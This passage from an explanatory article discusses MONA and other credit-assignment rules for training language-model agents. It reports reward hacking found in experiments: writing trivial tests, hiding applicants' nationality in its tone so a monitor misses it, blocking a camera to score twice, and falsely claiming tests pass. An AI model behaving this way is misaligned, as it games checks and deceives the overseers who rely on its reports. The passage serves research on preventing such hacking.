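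The bargaining itself contributed little to response quality. Replacing it with an equal split among sentences lowered the win rate against standard training from 53.3% to 51.4%. The bargaining had a larger effect on stability. The training objective fluctuated about six times as much with the equal split.

### Approving each action in advance

The most radical proposal is to stop dividing and adding altogether. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, have an overseer score each action by how useful it seems for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what it leads to. Training then favours the action with the highest score at that moment:

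$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \bigl[r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a)\bigr]$$

Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" because the overseer can consider consequences well beyond the single step that training optimizes. The agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer understands the purpose of every step.

MONA targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the hack needs at least two actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that weakens a check is credited for doing so when bad work later passes. With MONA, the agent gets only the approval given to the act of weakening the check. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not later ones.

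If the overseer's forecasts are accurate, MONA favours the same actions as time-order credit. The expected approval before an action is already fixed, so the action that raises it most also leaves it highest. But time-order credit usually relies on a forecast learned from the agent's own results, including results it achieved by tampering, while MONA's forecast comes from the overseer's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect forecasts lead to the best possible policy. Accurate forecasts of how an expert would do from each point lead to a policy at least as good as the expert's.

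The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings designed to encourage reward hacking. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to write. The agent earned a higher measured reward than with MONA, but its code did worse on thorough hidden tests.

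In the second setting, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the right decision always matched nationality, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model reached a score that should be impossible without knowing nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality.

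The agent had hidden the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but wrote that an English teacher with identical figures had "very little disposable income". With MONA, the agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the published data. With ordinary training, agents hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. The approval came from an ideal overseer and was calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended.

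### What the overseer must not see, and cannot foresee

MONA's protection weakens when approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the copy's success as the approval for the rewritten text. The agent learned to write in a tone that led the frozen copy to the profitable decision. Coalition values calculated by replaying a run have the same weakness, because they also reward whatever produces a good result.

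Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of forming approval by how safe they expect each to be. In the one they rank safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. In the second, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

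Heath tested imperfect overseers by training classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or a hack. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has learned so little would probably not have discovered the camera trick either, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence. In addition, one classifier learned to recognise hacks, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't detect.

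An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn good plans that the overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a mistake, so an overseer forecasting its value would have scored it low. Similarly, if an overseer doesn't see why the coding agent is reading an apparently unrelated log, the action gets a low score, and no number of successful repairs afterwards will raise it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first.

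MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into a single action. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Longer actions give the agent more opportunity to do this, so a developer has to keep them short enough for the overseer to judge.

### How an agent could gain without doing better work

Each rule rewards a different shortcut. The table includes the main rules from earlier sections for comparison:

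| Rule | What raises the score without better work | Observed in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every action | Anything that inflates the score of the whole run | Yes, such as adding an unrelated solved problem |
| Shapley shares | Actions that look good when others are missing, or copies of useful actions | Not tested |
| Time-order credit | A claim that raises the forecast for a while | Not tested |
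| Sum of step scores | More steps of a kind that scores well | Yes, planning without solving |
| Average step score | Trivial steps that are hard to get wrong | Yes |
| Step scores divided by their number, minus an average | Merging all the steps into one | Yes |
| Worst step | Leaving out anything that might score badly | Yes, "Thank you." |
| Bargained shares | Sentences to which the reward model is unusually sensitive | Not tested |
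| Approval of each action | Making the current action look more useful than it is | Not measured |

A rule described as "not tested" may still be vulnerable to hacking. Researchers have studied the step-score rules more closely for hacking, mostly on mathematics, where they can detect it by checking against a known answer.

Some shortcuts are also easier for a developer to notice than others. Padding, merging and empty responses all change the number or length of the steps, so a developer would see them in a simple chart, even without known answers. An action that misleads the overseer doesn't have to change either. Suppose the coding agent falsely writes that its edit passes every test. Under MONA, the agent has no reason to prepare that claim several turns in advance, but the claim can still raise the approval of the edit. To catch it, the overseer has to check the tests before giving the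 score.
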